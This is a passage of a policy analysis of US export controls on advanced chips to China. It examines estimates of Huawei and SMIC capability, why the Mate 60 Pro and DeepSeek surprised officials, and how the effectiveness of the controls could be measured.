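Opponents were selective too. In its letter, the Select Committee doubted that China could produce the 910C at scale "or even at all", although SMIC was already making some of the dies for the chip's predecessor. The Committee said Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a true rival to Nvidia's chips, but cited a Reuters report in which Huawei's chief executive said the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements. It also quoted SemiAnalysis, which Nvidia had used to argue the opposite. Bresnick estimated Huawei's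 output at less than 1 per cent of its American competitors' computing capacity, but counted only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips, about half the number of Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who opposes the sales, handled the uncertainty better. He assumed a high figure for Huawei's 2025 output, which favoured the other side, and still found Huawei far behind Nvidia. He calculated that Nvidia's lead would grow even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His conclusion about Huawei's relative size therefore does not depend on choosing a low figure. Supporters of the sales claimed that Huawei would soon have abundant chips, but that claim does depend on which estimate they use.

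### Honest disagreement or political pressure

Analysts can disagree honestly even when they see the same evidence. In the foundry example, a second analyst who started at 50 per cent instead of 20 would reach 75 per cent after the teardown. The first analyst would write "unlikely" and the second "likely", although they agreed on what the teardown showed. Each could explain their starting point and name evidence that would change their mind. As more evidence comes in, their estimates should move closer together.

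Pressure would leave different signs. An estimate might change just before a decision with no new evidence to explain it, a dissent might disappear between drafts, or an office's errors might always favour current policy. None of these proves pressure, since new evidence can arrive at a convenient time, so investigators would need dated drafts and the instructions analysts received. Intelligence analysts who feel pressured can complain to their own agency and then, in confidence, to an ombuds at ODNI, but that system does not cover BIS.

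Overruling analysts is also different from pressuring them, since a president may accept that a sale would help the Chinese military and still approve it for the sake of a trade deal. Pressuring staff to issue licences is different from pressuring them to change an estimate. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that, according to three people, Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If true, this could have left reviewers less time to raise concerns, but it is not evidence that anyone altered an intelligence judgement. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that some approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, so it would help to know what the Defense Department had recommended.

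In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 11 November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons told Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on Nvidia's exports. They also asked whether officials had overruled national security recommendations. The day before, Curi and Caputo (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that Lutnick was sent a security warning about Huang's relationship. Such a warning would justify checking Nvidia's claims about Huawei more carefully, but not assuming that they were false.

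Agencies may now face a direct test of their independence. President Trump declared that Huang was not a security threat. Days later, officials at the White House, the FBI and the CIA were still debating whether the Megaspeed executive had been a Chinese spy, according to AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026). This suggests that the president's statement had not settled the matter inside the government. It would be more worrying if officials suddenly agreed with him without new evidence.

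## Why officials have been surprised

Political pressure can distort an estimate that officials already have. But officials seemed to have no useful estimate at all in August 2023, when Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, or in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Politicians and journalists called both events surprises, a word that covers at least five different failures:

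| Failure | Earlier example | What would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody collected the evidence | Japan's aircraft carriers kept radio silence on their way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, and American listeners lost track of them | More or better sources |
| Analysts had the evidence but misread it | In 1973 Israeli analysts took Egypt's preparations for war to be an exercise | Analysts who test other explanations |
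| A correct warning did not reach the decision-maker | In July 2001 an FBI agent warned about extremists at flight schools, but the bureau's leaders did not see the memo before September's attacks | Faster and wider distribution |
| The decision-maker did not believe the warning | Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of the German invasion in 1941 | Analysts whom leaders trust |
| Only the public was surprised | American intelligence had told the government that a Soviet satellite was possible in 1957, the year of Sputnik | A better public explanation |

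A government has to know which failure it suffered before it can choose a remedy, since more spies would not have changed Stalin's mind. People sometimes call an event a surprise even though the warning was public. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that in 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

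### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of surprise. It distinguishes "signals", evidence that points to a particular danger, from "noise", evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. In 1941 American code-breakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including requests for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. But Tokyo wanted similar details about other ports, and other evidence pointed to attacks on the Philippines, Thailand or the Soviet Union. The messages about Pearl Harbor stood out only after the attack. Similarly, an order for etching machines is hard to recognize as a signal among hundreds of other orders until a Chinese phone with a 7 nm chip goes on sale.

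In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who receive intelligence, less often from analysts and seldom from the people who collect it. Evidence is ambiguous, leaders are busy and have beliefs of their own, and every reform has drawbacks. If analysts always report the worst case, they raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the majority view, colleagues soon treat the exercise as a formality. Betts concluded that governments can reduce the number of failures but should also prepare to be wrong. For export controls, this means choosing rules that would still make sense if China turned out to be a generation ahead of the estimate.

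The main reply to Wohlstetter and Betts is that they concentrated on disasters and paid too little attention to warnings that worked. Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar, compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. The Americans had no message naming Pearl Harbor as the target, but before Midway code-breakers worked out the target and the approximate date, and Admiral Nimitz believed them and prepared an ambush. Levite concluded that the quality of the evidence mattered more than the amount of noise around it. Erik Dahl compared successes and failures in a 2013 book and found that precise warnings often prevented attacks when leaders were willing to listen, while general warnings seldom did.

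Midway is a favourable example, because leaders already at war need little persuading that the enemy may attack. But Levite and Dahl's approach of asking how precise the available evidence was is still useful for examining the two Chinese surprises.

### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

Huawei could design a 7 nm phone chip long before 2023. In late 2018, according to CSIS, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both. In September 2020, American rules stopped TSMC from making them for Huawei, which had reportedly used up its stock by the third quarter of 2022. Outsiders did not know whether SMIC could take TSMC's place.

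Some evidence of SMIC's capabilities was public by July 2022, when a teardown revealed its 7 nm technology in a Bitcoin-mining chip. A mining chip repeats one simple circuit many times, whereas a phone processor combines many kinds of circuit with a lot of memory. TechInsights said in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that the chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" that could also make dense memory. Abt, writing for the firm in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, said SMIC's capacity was probably very limited.

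Specialists had expected the chip. Clarke writes in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had long known that customers had sent SMIC finished designs for the process. In October 2022, three months after the teardown, BIS issued rules to stop Chinese factories from making processors at 14 or 16 nm and below. SMIC had already made chips below that threshold and still had the machines it had used to make them.

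Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, was visiting China. On 3 September, according to Asia Times, TechInsights identified SMIC as the maker of the phone's processor. Two days later Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said he would not comment on the chip until the government knew more about "precisely its character and composition", the South China Morning Post reported.

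Republican committee chairs then reminded BIS, in a letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), that they had already written to it about loopholes in its rules on Huawei and SMIC. They had warned that the rules were weak, but not specifically that SMIC was about to supply Huawei with phone processors.

At a House Science Committee hearing on 19 September, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told Raimondo that Beijing had "bushwhacked" her and had chosen the timing deliberately. He called the phone proof that China had 7 nm capability, although the Bitcoin chip had shown that 14 months earlier. The Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023) reported that she said she was surprised, but in the transcript of her reply to Issa, in the committee's *CHIPS on the Table* (2024), she settled on the word "upset".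 She added that the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale".

At a Senate hearing on 4 October, Raimondo called reports of the chip "incredibly disturbing" and said that "we need different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*). In December she called the chip "deeply concerning" and promised the strongest possible action (Xie 2023, *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*).

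By April 2024, Raimondo was saying of the same chip, "What it tells me is the export controls are working," because it was years behind what the United States had (CBS News, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production*, 2024). This does not strictly contradict her calling it disturbing, since a chip can be disturbing and still be worse than its maker could have produced without the controls. But the lag alone was weak evidence that the controls were working. SMIC was behind TSMC before any of these controls existed, and Bloomberg Law's *Raimondo Says Huawei's Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024) noted that 7 nm was generations ahead of where Washington had hoped to stop China.

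Officials had no good reason to be surprised that the process existed. The news in August 2023 was that SMIC could make a whole phone processor and that Huawei would put it in a flagship phone. Precise evidence of that, such as Huawei's orders or SMIC's production schedule, was inside the two companies. If no agency had obtained it, the failure was in collecting intelligence. If an agency did have it, either the failure came at a later stage or nothing failed and Raimondo was upset only about the timing.

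### What "at scale" meant

Raimondo did not say how many chips would count as production at scale, and the number depends on the product. A wafer holds about 580 phone dies of 110 mm² each. Even at a yield of 15 per cent, the low figure CSIS mentioned at the time, about 87 would work, so SMIC could make enough processors for 10 million phones a year with fewer than 10,000 wafers a month. The chips would be expensive, but Huawei might accept that for its best phone.

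AI accelerators are far harder to make. If defects leave only 15 per cent of such small dies working, the Poisson formula implies that only about one in 100,000 dies the size of the Ascend 910C's would work. At that yield, the same factory could supply millions of phones but almost no accelerators. The officials' term "at scale" was a poor one because it hid this difference, which mattered greatly to a government worried about AI.

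BIS officials still doubted that SMIC could make the chips at scale. Thea Kendler told a House panel that SMIC could barely make enough of them. Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips* cited Huawei's plans to sell tens of millions of phones in 2023 and 2024 as evidence against this. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called the process low-yield, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*. Fortune (2024) reported the same month that Commerce officials still saw no evidence of production at scale.

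Months after the phone had shown that SMIC could do more than expected, Estevez, the official responsible for the controls, was still predicting decline. He told Congress that SMIC had bought its machines before the controls covered them, but that they "will ossify over time and that process will be degraded", Silicon UK reported. Chinese engineers would certainly find it harder to maintain American machines without the manufacturers' help. Even so, SMIC expanded its 7 nm capacity, and by the end of 2025 it was selling chips made with the denser N+3 process.

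### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

Much more public information was available about DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief points out that in 2023, the year the company was founded, Chinese media published admiring profiles describing its large new office and its ambition to build artificial general intelligence. Its home city of Hangzhou offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year toward compute costs.

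Stronger evidence followed in 2024. In May, DeepSeek released the weights of its V2 model with a detailed technical paper, and its low prices forced larger Chinese companies to cut theirs. Private firms, including SemiAnalysis, wrote about the model. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese publication that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. By the autumn, some Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek's chatbot. On 20 November, the company released a public preview of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said that it matched an early version of OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics.

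DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and the full R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Much of investors' alarm was about V3's low training cost, which DeepSeek had made public a month earlier.

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, claimed that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands". But Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that Biden had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips to protect the American lead. Neither Trump's remark nor Leavitt's shows whether an agency had warned the White House.

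Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence community was "caught off guard" by DeepSeek, according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025). His statement is the best public evidence that the agencies themselves failed, because he can read classified reports that journalists and most politicians cannot. But it does not show whether collectors missed DeepSeek or analysts underrated it. Warner also may not have seen all the relevant intelligence, because agencies do not give Congress everything they give the president.

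The Cipher Brief also infers that agencies did some early research but never issued a proper warning, though it acknowledges that much of the evidence is secret. This is plausible, but the Pentagon employees are poor evidence for it, because they may have been curious about a new chatbot. Officials may also have had classified warnings about SMIC's work for Huawei. Unless the government releases dated reports, outsiders cannot rule out that someone gave a correct warning in either case and nobody read it.

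The warning signs also look clearer in hindsight than they were. Suppose analysts had followed 100 promising Chinese AI companies, two of which would soon match the Americans. If those two received glowing press profiles, but so did 30 others, only two of the 32 profiled companies would have deserved a warning. Analysts could have narrowed the list by testing the companies' models. If the two strongest companies and only three others passed a hard test, two of the remaining five would have deserved a warning.

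The analysts could have run such tests on V2 from May 2024 because DeepSeek had published the weights. In this respect the case supports Betts's critics, since precise evidence was easy to get months in advance. By late November, the analysts could have warned from public sources alone that DeepSeek would soon release a model close to o1.

### Which explanations fit both cases

Language was only a small part of why DeepSeek and Huawei surprised American officials, although the most common explanation is that agencies neglect open sources in Chinese. DeepSeek wrote its technical papers in English, and a Canadian company published the finding about SMIC's Bitcoin chip in English. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of chip smuggling, told the House Science Committee that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known, yet its impact still surprised Washington.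 American agencies have neglected open sources before. Fortune (2023) describes a congressional review of classified reports on Covid-19 from December 2019 and January 2020, which found that the most useful early warnings came from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, not from spies or intercepts.

A better explanation is that many people in Washington thought export controls limited what China could do. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes the conventional wisdom that American developers had a decisive advantage, partly because they could afford huge amounts of compute. The controls were meant to preserve that advantage. Someone who believed this could easily have dismissed a strong result from a small Chinese company as a fluke or an exaggeration.

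For chips, too, engineers knew that China was not strictly limited to 14 nm. Van Gerven wrote in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that SMIC's achievement should not have surprised anyone, because older lithography machines can reach 7 nm and Chinese companies had only recently lost access to them. Assuming a limit was convenient for officials who had written the controls, and Estevez's prediction suggests that officials still held this assumption after the first surprise.

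People also misjudged what a first sample showed about mass production. Issa treated one phone as proof of a national capability, while Commerce officials saw the difficulties of early production and expected them to last. The 2022 chip was reasonable evidence that SMIC's output was small at the time, but not that it would stay small. This explanation does not fit DeepSeek, because once a developer has trained a model and released its weights, copying it costs almost nothing, and there is no production to scale up. The closest equivalent was treating the cost of one training run as the whole cost of building an AI company.

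Chinese secrecy explains much more of officials' surprise about Huawei than about DeepSeek. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) argued that China's restrictions on due diligence left BIS and American companies with "essentially no means" to verify where SMIC used licensed equipment. These restrictions limited what officials could learn about production for Huawei. DeepSeek kept quiet about how many chips it owned, but published its models and explained how it had built them.

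A shortage of technical specialists may have contributed to both surprises. In 2022 even experts disagreed about whether SMIC's process counted as 7 nm, and an official with no engineer to ask might have dropped the question. Understanding why V2 was so cheap to run also took some expertise. But leading American developers employ many of the world's best AI researchers, and many of them were surprised too.

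OpenAI had told National Security Council and Energy Department officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, according to The Washington Times (2025). The estimate was reasonable judging by release dates, since the full R1 came out just over four months after the first public version of o1. However, "competition" may have meant American rivals, and officials who relied on the estimate would not have learned which Chinese company was closest. They might also have found the lead reassuring, even though it meant a rival could match the best current model within about six months.

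The belief in a ceiling is the only one of these explanations that fits both cases well. It would also have made other improvements less useful, because an analyst who held it might still have explained away the evidence, even with more Chinese articles, better sources and a chip engineer to consult.

### Warnings in 2026

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency publicly warned about distillation, describing Chinese efforts to copy American models as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Anthropic had made its own accusations public seven months earlier. The agencies may have warned companies privately in the meantime, so this may not have been another surprise, but the first detailed public evidence came from Anthropic, which could see its own customers' accounts.

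In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The government has since told companies more. In December The Washington Post reported that a new CIA unit was briefing American AI developers on where China's work was advancing or struggling. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Congress knows about the unit.

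Such briefings could have helped before DeepSeek's release, because companies understood the models and agencies could collect information that companies could not. But if OpenAI tells the CIA that China is six months behind and the CIA repeats this to Anthropic, Anthropic may take it as independent confirmation. To avoid this, the CIA would need to tell companies which judgements rest on its own evidence and which came from another developer.

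### Warnings that proved too high

Officials have also overestimated foreign technology. The White House's estimate of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026 now looks far too high. In 2024, Mint reports, the Biden administration worried that Chinese spies and soldiers might leap ahead in adopting AI. Two years later, the Center for a New American Security judged that China's leading models were still not in wide military use. That does not make the worry a mistake, because it was about what might happen. It also encouraged American agencies to experiment with AI themselves.

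The fear of falling behind in AI goes back at least to 1964, when the CIA was worrying about Soviet progress in "artificial-intelligence", according to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026). The Soviet Union never gained a lead in the field, but the CIA may have been studying a possible threat without predicting it.

The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was wrong, partly because of an earlier surprise. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American agencies had believed. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that this experience had made analysts reluctant to underestimate Iraq again. They became too ready to treat ambiguous evidence, such as the aluminium tubes, as proof of a weapons programme.

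Something similar may have happened with Huawei. After the Mate 60 Pro and DeepSeek, officials would have looked foolish if they underestimated China again, but they could defend an overestimate as caution. The White House also wanted to justify selling the H200, and outsiders cannot tell how much either motive mattered.

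## What it means for an export control to work

Gina Raimondo said both that Huawei's phone chip was disturbing and that it showed the export controls were working. Each judgment fits a different goal for the controls. An official who wanted to stop SMIC at 14 nm would see the chip as evidence that the controls had failed, while one who wanted to keep China behind would see it as evidence that they had succeeded.

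### What the controls are for

Officials have given at least five goals for the export controls. BIS has said that China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and spy, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The October 2022 rule also covered chipmaking machines and supercomputers, so it was also meant to slow China's chip factories and limit its AI compute. A month before the rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a fifth goal when he told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

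The measures and time horizons below are reasonable choices, not official targets.

| Goal | What to measure | When to judge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny military use | Controlled chips in Chinese weapons programmes and military laboratories | One to two years for purchases, ten or more for weapons |
| Slow chipmaking | The most advanced node in volume production, its yield and monthly wafers | Three to ten years |
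| Limit AI compute | Working accelerators, owned or rented, adjusted for speed | One to three years |
| Keep a lead | Months between an American chip or model and a Chinese equal | Every year |
| Keep China dependent on American suppliers | American companies' share of Chinese spending on chips and equipment | Five to ten years |

Sullivan's goal is the hardest to judge because it calls for the largest possible lead, and any lead could have been larger. The older policy set a target in generations, so an analyst could count them and say whether the lead was big enough.

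Even a goal that sounds precise, such as limiting compute, can be measured in more than one way. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, which would put China far behind. But the paper argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match the best American developers. The largest American training runs then used about 100,000 chips, and China had many times that number. The Chinese total was probably too high, because it included 1.9 million Ascends for 2024 and 2025, while Patel and colleagues estimated shipments of about 1.3 million. Correcting it would still leave China far behind in total and with many times 100,000 chips.

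CSIS argues that because export controls lack well-defined measures of success, analysts measure what is easy to count instead of what matters, and switch between praising and condemning the controls from one month to the next.

The goals also conflict. Selling China the H200 may keep its developers using Nvidia's software, but it also gives them more compute. According to Roll Call (2026), Gregory Meeks, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted in January to prohibit H200 sales, which the administration was planning to approve. Similarly, a Chinese factory that still buys American etching machines remains dependent on them but also makes more chips with them. Denying chips to the military would interfere least with trade if officials could tell military buyers from civilian ones. The October 2022 rule was based on the assumption that they often could not, and it required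 licences even when the exact use was unknown.

### One set of numbers, several verdicts

Suppose a country under export controls makes 300 AI chips a year and obtains 200 more by diversion. Without the controls, it would have imported 1,000 and made only 200, because its companies would have preferred foreign chips.

| Source of chips | With controls | Without controls | Effect of controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
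| Own production | 300 | 200 | +100 |
| Legal imports | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Diversion | 200 | 0 | +200 |
| Total | 500 | 1,200 | −700 |

The controls cut the country's supply by 700 chips, or 58 per cent. An official who wanted to limit its compute would say they worked. But the controls also raised the country's own production by half, so an official who wanted to keep it dependent on foreign suppliers, or to hold back its chip industry, would say they backfired. Both officials are right about the numbers but judge the controls against different goals. If a weapons laboratory in that country needs just 50 good chips, the 200 diverted ones are enough, and the controls have failed to keep the military from getting the chips it needs.

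Counting chips can also understate the effect of export controls. If a domestic chip does half as much work as an imported one, the country has the equivalent of 350 imported chips with the controls and 1,100 without them, so the controls cut its computing power by 68 per cent.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Nobody can observe the figures in the "without controls" column, and the year before the controls is a poor substitute because supply could have grown since then. Suppose the country made 100 chips and imported 400 that year, for a total of 500. It still has 500 a year later, so the controls seem to have done nothing, although its supply would have more than doubled without them.

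Demand for AI chips rose quickly almost everywhere after 2022, so a fair comparison has to allow for growth that would have happened without the controls. An analyst could assume that China's purchases would have grown as fast as those of other countries. That would probably overstate the controls' effect, because chips were scarce and some that China could not buy went to other customers, whose purchases therefore grew faster.

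In 2014, Beijing set up a national fund to invest in chip companies, and the next year's Made in China 2025 plan led to a target of meeting 70 per cent of domestic chip demand by 2025. Rep. Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, said that Beijing's "long-standing drive for semiconductor self-reliance has accelerated" since 2022. Even if that is true, the timing alone does not show how much of the acceleration the controls caused. 2022 is also not a clean starting point, because Washington had been restricting Huawei since 2019.

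Stockpiling distorts the figures in the other direction. A factory that normally buys 100 machines a year might buy 160 in the year before an expected ban and need only 40 in the year after. Its purchases would fall by 75 per cent, yet over the two years it would have bought the same 200 machines as without the ban. GAO reports that BIS tried to limit stockpiling by making its 2022 and 2023 rules enforceable before the public comment period ended. Even so, buyers had often read about a rule in the press or guessed that it was coming.

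The rules also kept changing. In 2026 they began to cover foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. An analyst who compares 2022 with 2026 is measuring the combined effect of many rules, some of which officials relaxed in between.

GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) improves on before-and-after comparison by comparing Russia with a weighted average of other countries, called a "synthetic control". Economists started with 20 candidate countries and chose weights so that the average resembled Russia between 2017 and 2021 in growth, inflation, income, oil earnings and other respects. The final average included Poland, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan. Russia's real growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than the synthetic control's, but the difference was not statistically significant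 in 2023 or 2024. The method could not separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the war, which began at the same time.

It would be harder to build an artificial China from a mixture of other countries. No mixture has a chip market of similar size and a government that spends as much on its own industry, and the American rules have also changed what other countries can buy and sell. Analysts can instead estimate what would have happened without the controls from Chinese companies' planned orders or Nvidia's earlier market share, but the estimate then depends on their assumptions about what those companies would have done.

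### When to give the verdict

In the example, the controls raise domestic production, which could eventually outweigh the lost imports. Suppose the country's own output grows by 50 per cent a year with the controls and 20 per cent without them, while imports and diversion stay the same. In the fifth year it would gain about 1,720 chips with the controls and 1,415 without them. An analyst looking only at that year would conclude that the controls had increased its supply. Over all five years, however, it would still have obtained about 1,500 fewer chips with the controls than without them, and its cumulative total would not be higher with them until the seventh year.

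The crossover year depends heavily on the growth rates. If controls on equipment also held the growth of domestic production to 20 per cent, the crossover would not come until the thirteenth year. Holding imports at 1,000 also favours the argument that controls backfire. If imports would have grown by 20 per cent a year, the original crossover would move from the fifth year to the seventh.

CSIS, by contrast, expects export controls to become more effective over time. It argues that China can match American training runs for now by combining smuggled chips, weaker chips bought legally and chips it makes itself, but that this will no longer be enough when a single leading model needs millions of chips. The disagreement is about whether Chinese production will grow faster than the number of chips needed to stay competitive. Even if a control leaves China with more chips in the end, it could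 be worth having if a few years' lead in AI brings a lasting advantage.

### How a control loses its effect, and what it costs

A buyer who loses access to an American product may find an equivalent elsewhere. BIS's regulations call this foreign availability, which exists when a non-American source offers goods of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. If another country sold 400 equivalent chips in the example, the total would rise to 900 and the effect of the controls would shrink from 700 chips to 300. The American seller would still lose the same number of sales. Companies told GAO that this was a bigger worry for equipment makers, whose foreign competitors are not always subject to the same rules, than for chip designers.

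Substitution means meeting the same need with something different. A Chinese developer might replace one Nvidia chip with several Ascend chips, or rewrite its software to need fewer chips. Leakage is another name for diversion, the source of 200 chips in the example. More inspectors could reduce leakage, and agreements with allies could reduce foreign availability, but neither would stop a developer from writing better software.

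A control can achieve its goal and still cost the controlling country more than it is worth. In the example, the American manufacturer loses only 800 sales, because it still sold the 200 diverted chips. When chips are scarce, it may sell most of the 800 to other customers, but a maker of etching machines may not have other buyers waiting. Companies also warned in public comments that foreign buyers were replacing American parts. This could leave less money for research and weaken the American lead the controls are supposed to protect. Some companies had hired lawyers to interpret rules so complex that, by one account, two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways.

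### Poor enforcement or a poor rule

To tell whether weak enforcement caused a disappointing result, an analyst can ask what would have happened if everyone had obeyed the rule. If the goal in the example were to keep the country below 400 chips, enforcement would have failed, because the country has 500 but would have only 300 without diversion. If the goal were to keep it below 250, the rule would fail even with perfect enforcement. In practice, buyers who could no longer get smuggled chips might order more from domestic factories, so the supply without diversion could be higher than 300.

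Nvidia sold the A800 legally, so the problem was a poor rule, and more inspectors could not have helped. H100s were smuggled because enforcement failed, while chips could be rented in Malaysia before November 2026 because of another gap in the rules. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect even while BIS declined to enforce it, so studying its results would reveal little about how it would have worked if enforced.

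### What Commerce has to evaluate

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce must report to Congress by 31 December each year on how far export controls have addressed threats to national security and how they have affected American scientific and technological leadership. But the law sets no targets, and auditors have complained for two decades about how Commerce measures success.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2006) found that BIS had never systematically checked whether its controls protected American interests. BIS measured how quickly it handled the first steps of a licence application, and otherwise relied on intelligence reports and anecdotes. Commerce disagreed with the findings, but in January 2008 BIS began measuring effectiveness by the percentage of shipments that complied with its licensing rules. GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. But that percentage is a poor measure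 of results, because every lawful shipment of A800s would have raised it.

In January 2024, Senators Romney and Hassan (2024) asked GAO to assess how effective the new chip controls were. GAO's report that December explains how BIS wrote the rules and how companies were coping with them, but states that the auditors "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had carried out its checks in China and Hong Kong on time and taken the required steps against violators, but not whether the controls were effective.

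GAO came closest to an answer in its 2025 report on Russia. Commerce had estimated how much the controls raised Russia's costs, but had not decided beforehand how large an increase would count as success. Commerce officials told GAO that the effectiveness of export controls is difficult to measure. GAO accepted this but thought Commerce could still set targets, such as a specific fall in Russia's imports of the parts its weapons need most. Commerce agreed to set targets and assess its progress, although GAO still listed both recommendations as open in June 2026. Targets would stop officials from choosing the standard after seeing the result, but would not show whether the controls caused a fall in imports.

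### The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act

In April 2026, Stanton and his Republican colleague Darrell Issa introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (H.R. 8287), which would require such an evaluation for China. The State Department's intelligence bureau would lead the work and report to Congress within 360 days. The head of BIS and the Director of National Intelligence would have to coordinate with the bureau. The report would be public, with a classified annex if necessary.

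The three agencies would list every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. For each control, they would give the original goal and assess the effects on China's military, chip production and AI, and on American companies' revenue. If American companies had lost sales, the agencies would say whether those sales went to allied or Chinese competitors. They would also consider foreign availability, decide whether each control had achieved its stated security objective, and name any controls that had failed while doing disproportionate harm to American industry.

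Recording the original goal is a good idea because it makes it harder to judge an old rule by a new purpose. Giving the lead to State also means BIS would not be evaluating its own work. But the bill as introduced sets no time horizon and does not require a counterfactual. It also states that the controls "have impacted" China's military modernisation, chip industry and AI development, which is part of what the agencies are supposed to find out. The agencies would have to consult chip companies, which know their Chinese customers well but have money at stake in the answer.

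Assessing each control separately will be difficult because the effect of one depends on the others. Suppose a shortage of memory limits a country to 300 chips, while its factories could make dies for 400. Lifting only the control on chipmaking equipment would add no chips, and lifting only the control on memory would add 100. An evaluator might call the equipment control useless, although it would limit production to 400 chips if memory were plentiful.

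The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that members approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In June, Stanton's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the same evaluation to the annual defence bill. Negotiators released the text of that bill, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) describes three chip measures in it, but not the evaluation. The three measures would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make companies track their chips, and press allies to restrict more equipment sales. If they become law, anyone evaluating the earlier controls will have to separate the effects of those controls from the effects of the new measures.

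## What the evidence on the chip controls shows

No agency has published an evaluation like the one the Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act would require, but economists have studied parts of the question using trade records, company accounts and patents. Most of them compare products or companies affected by the controls with similar ones that were not. This works for outcomes such as exports and revenue, which many firms report. But SMIC has no close equivalent in China, and the country has only a handful of leading AI developers, so analysts of advanced chips and AI models have to argue about what would have happened without the controls.

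### Trade in chips and chipmaking machines

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, studied monthly exports of 32 kinds of chips, wafers and chipmaking machines between January 2017 and August 2024. The exporters were the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. The economists examined four rounds of American rules that covered buyers anywhere in China, and left out Entity List restrictions on single companies. Their method is called a triple difference:

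*effect = (controlled goods to China − controlled goods elsewhere) − (other goods to China − other goods elsewhere)*

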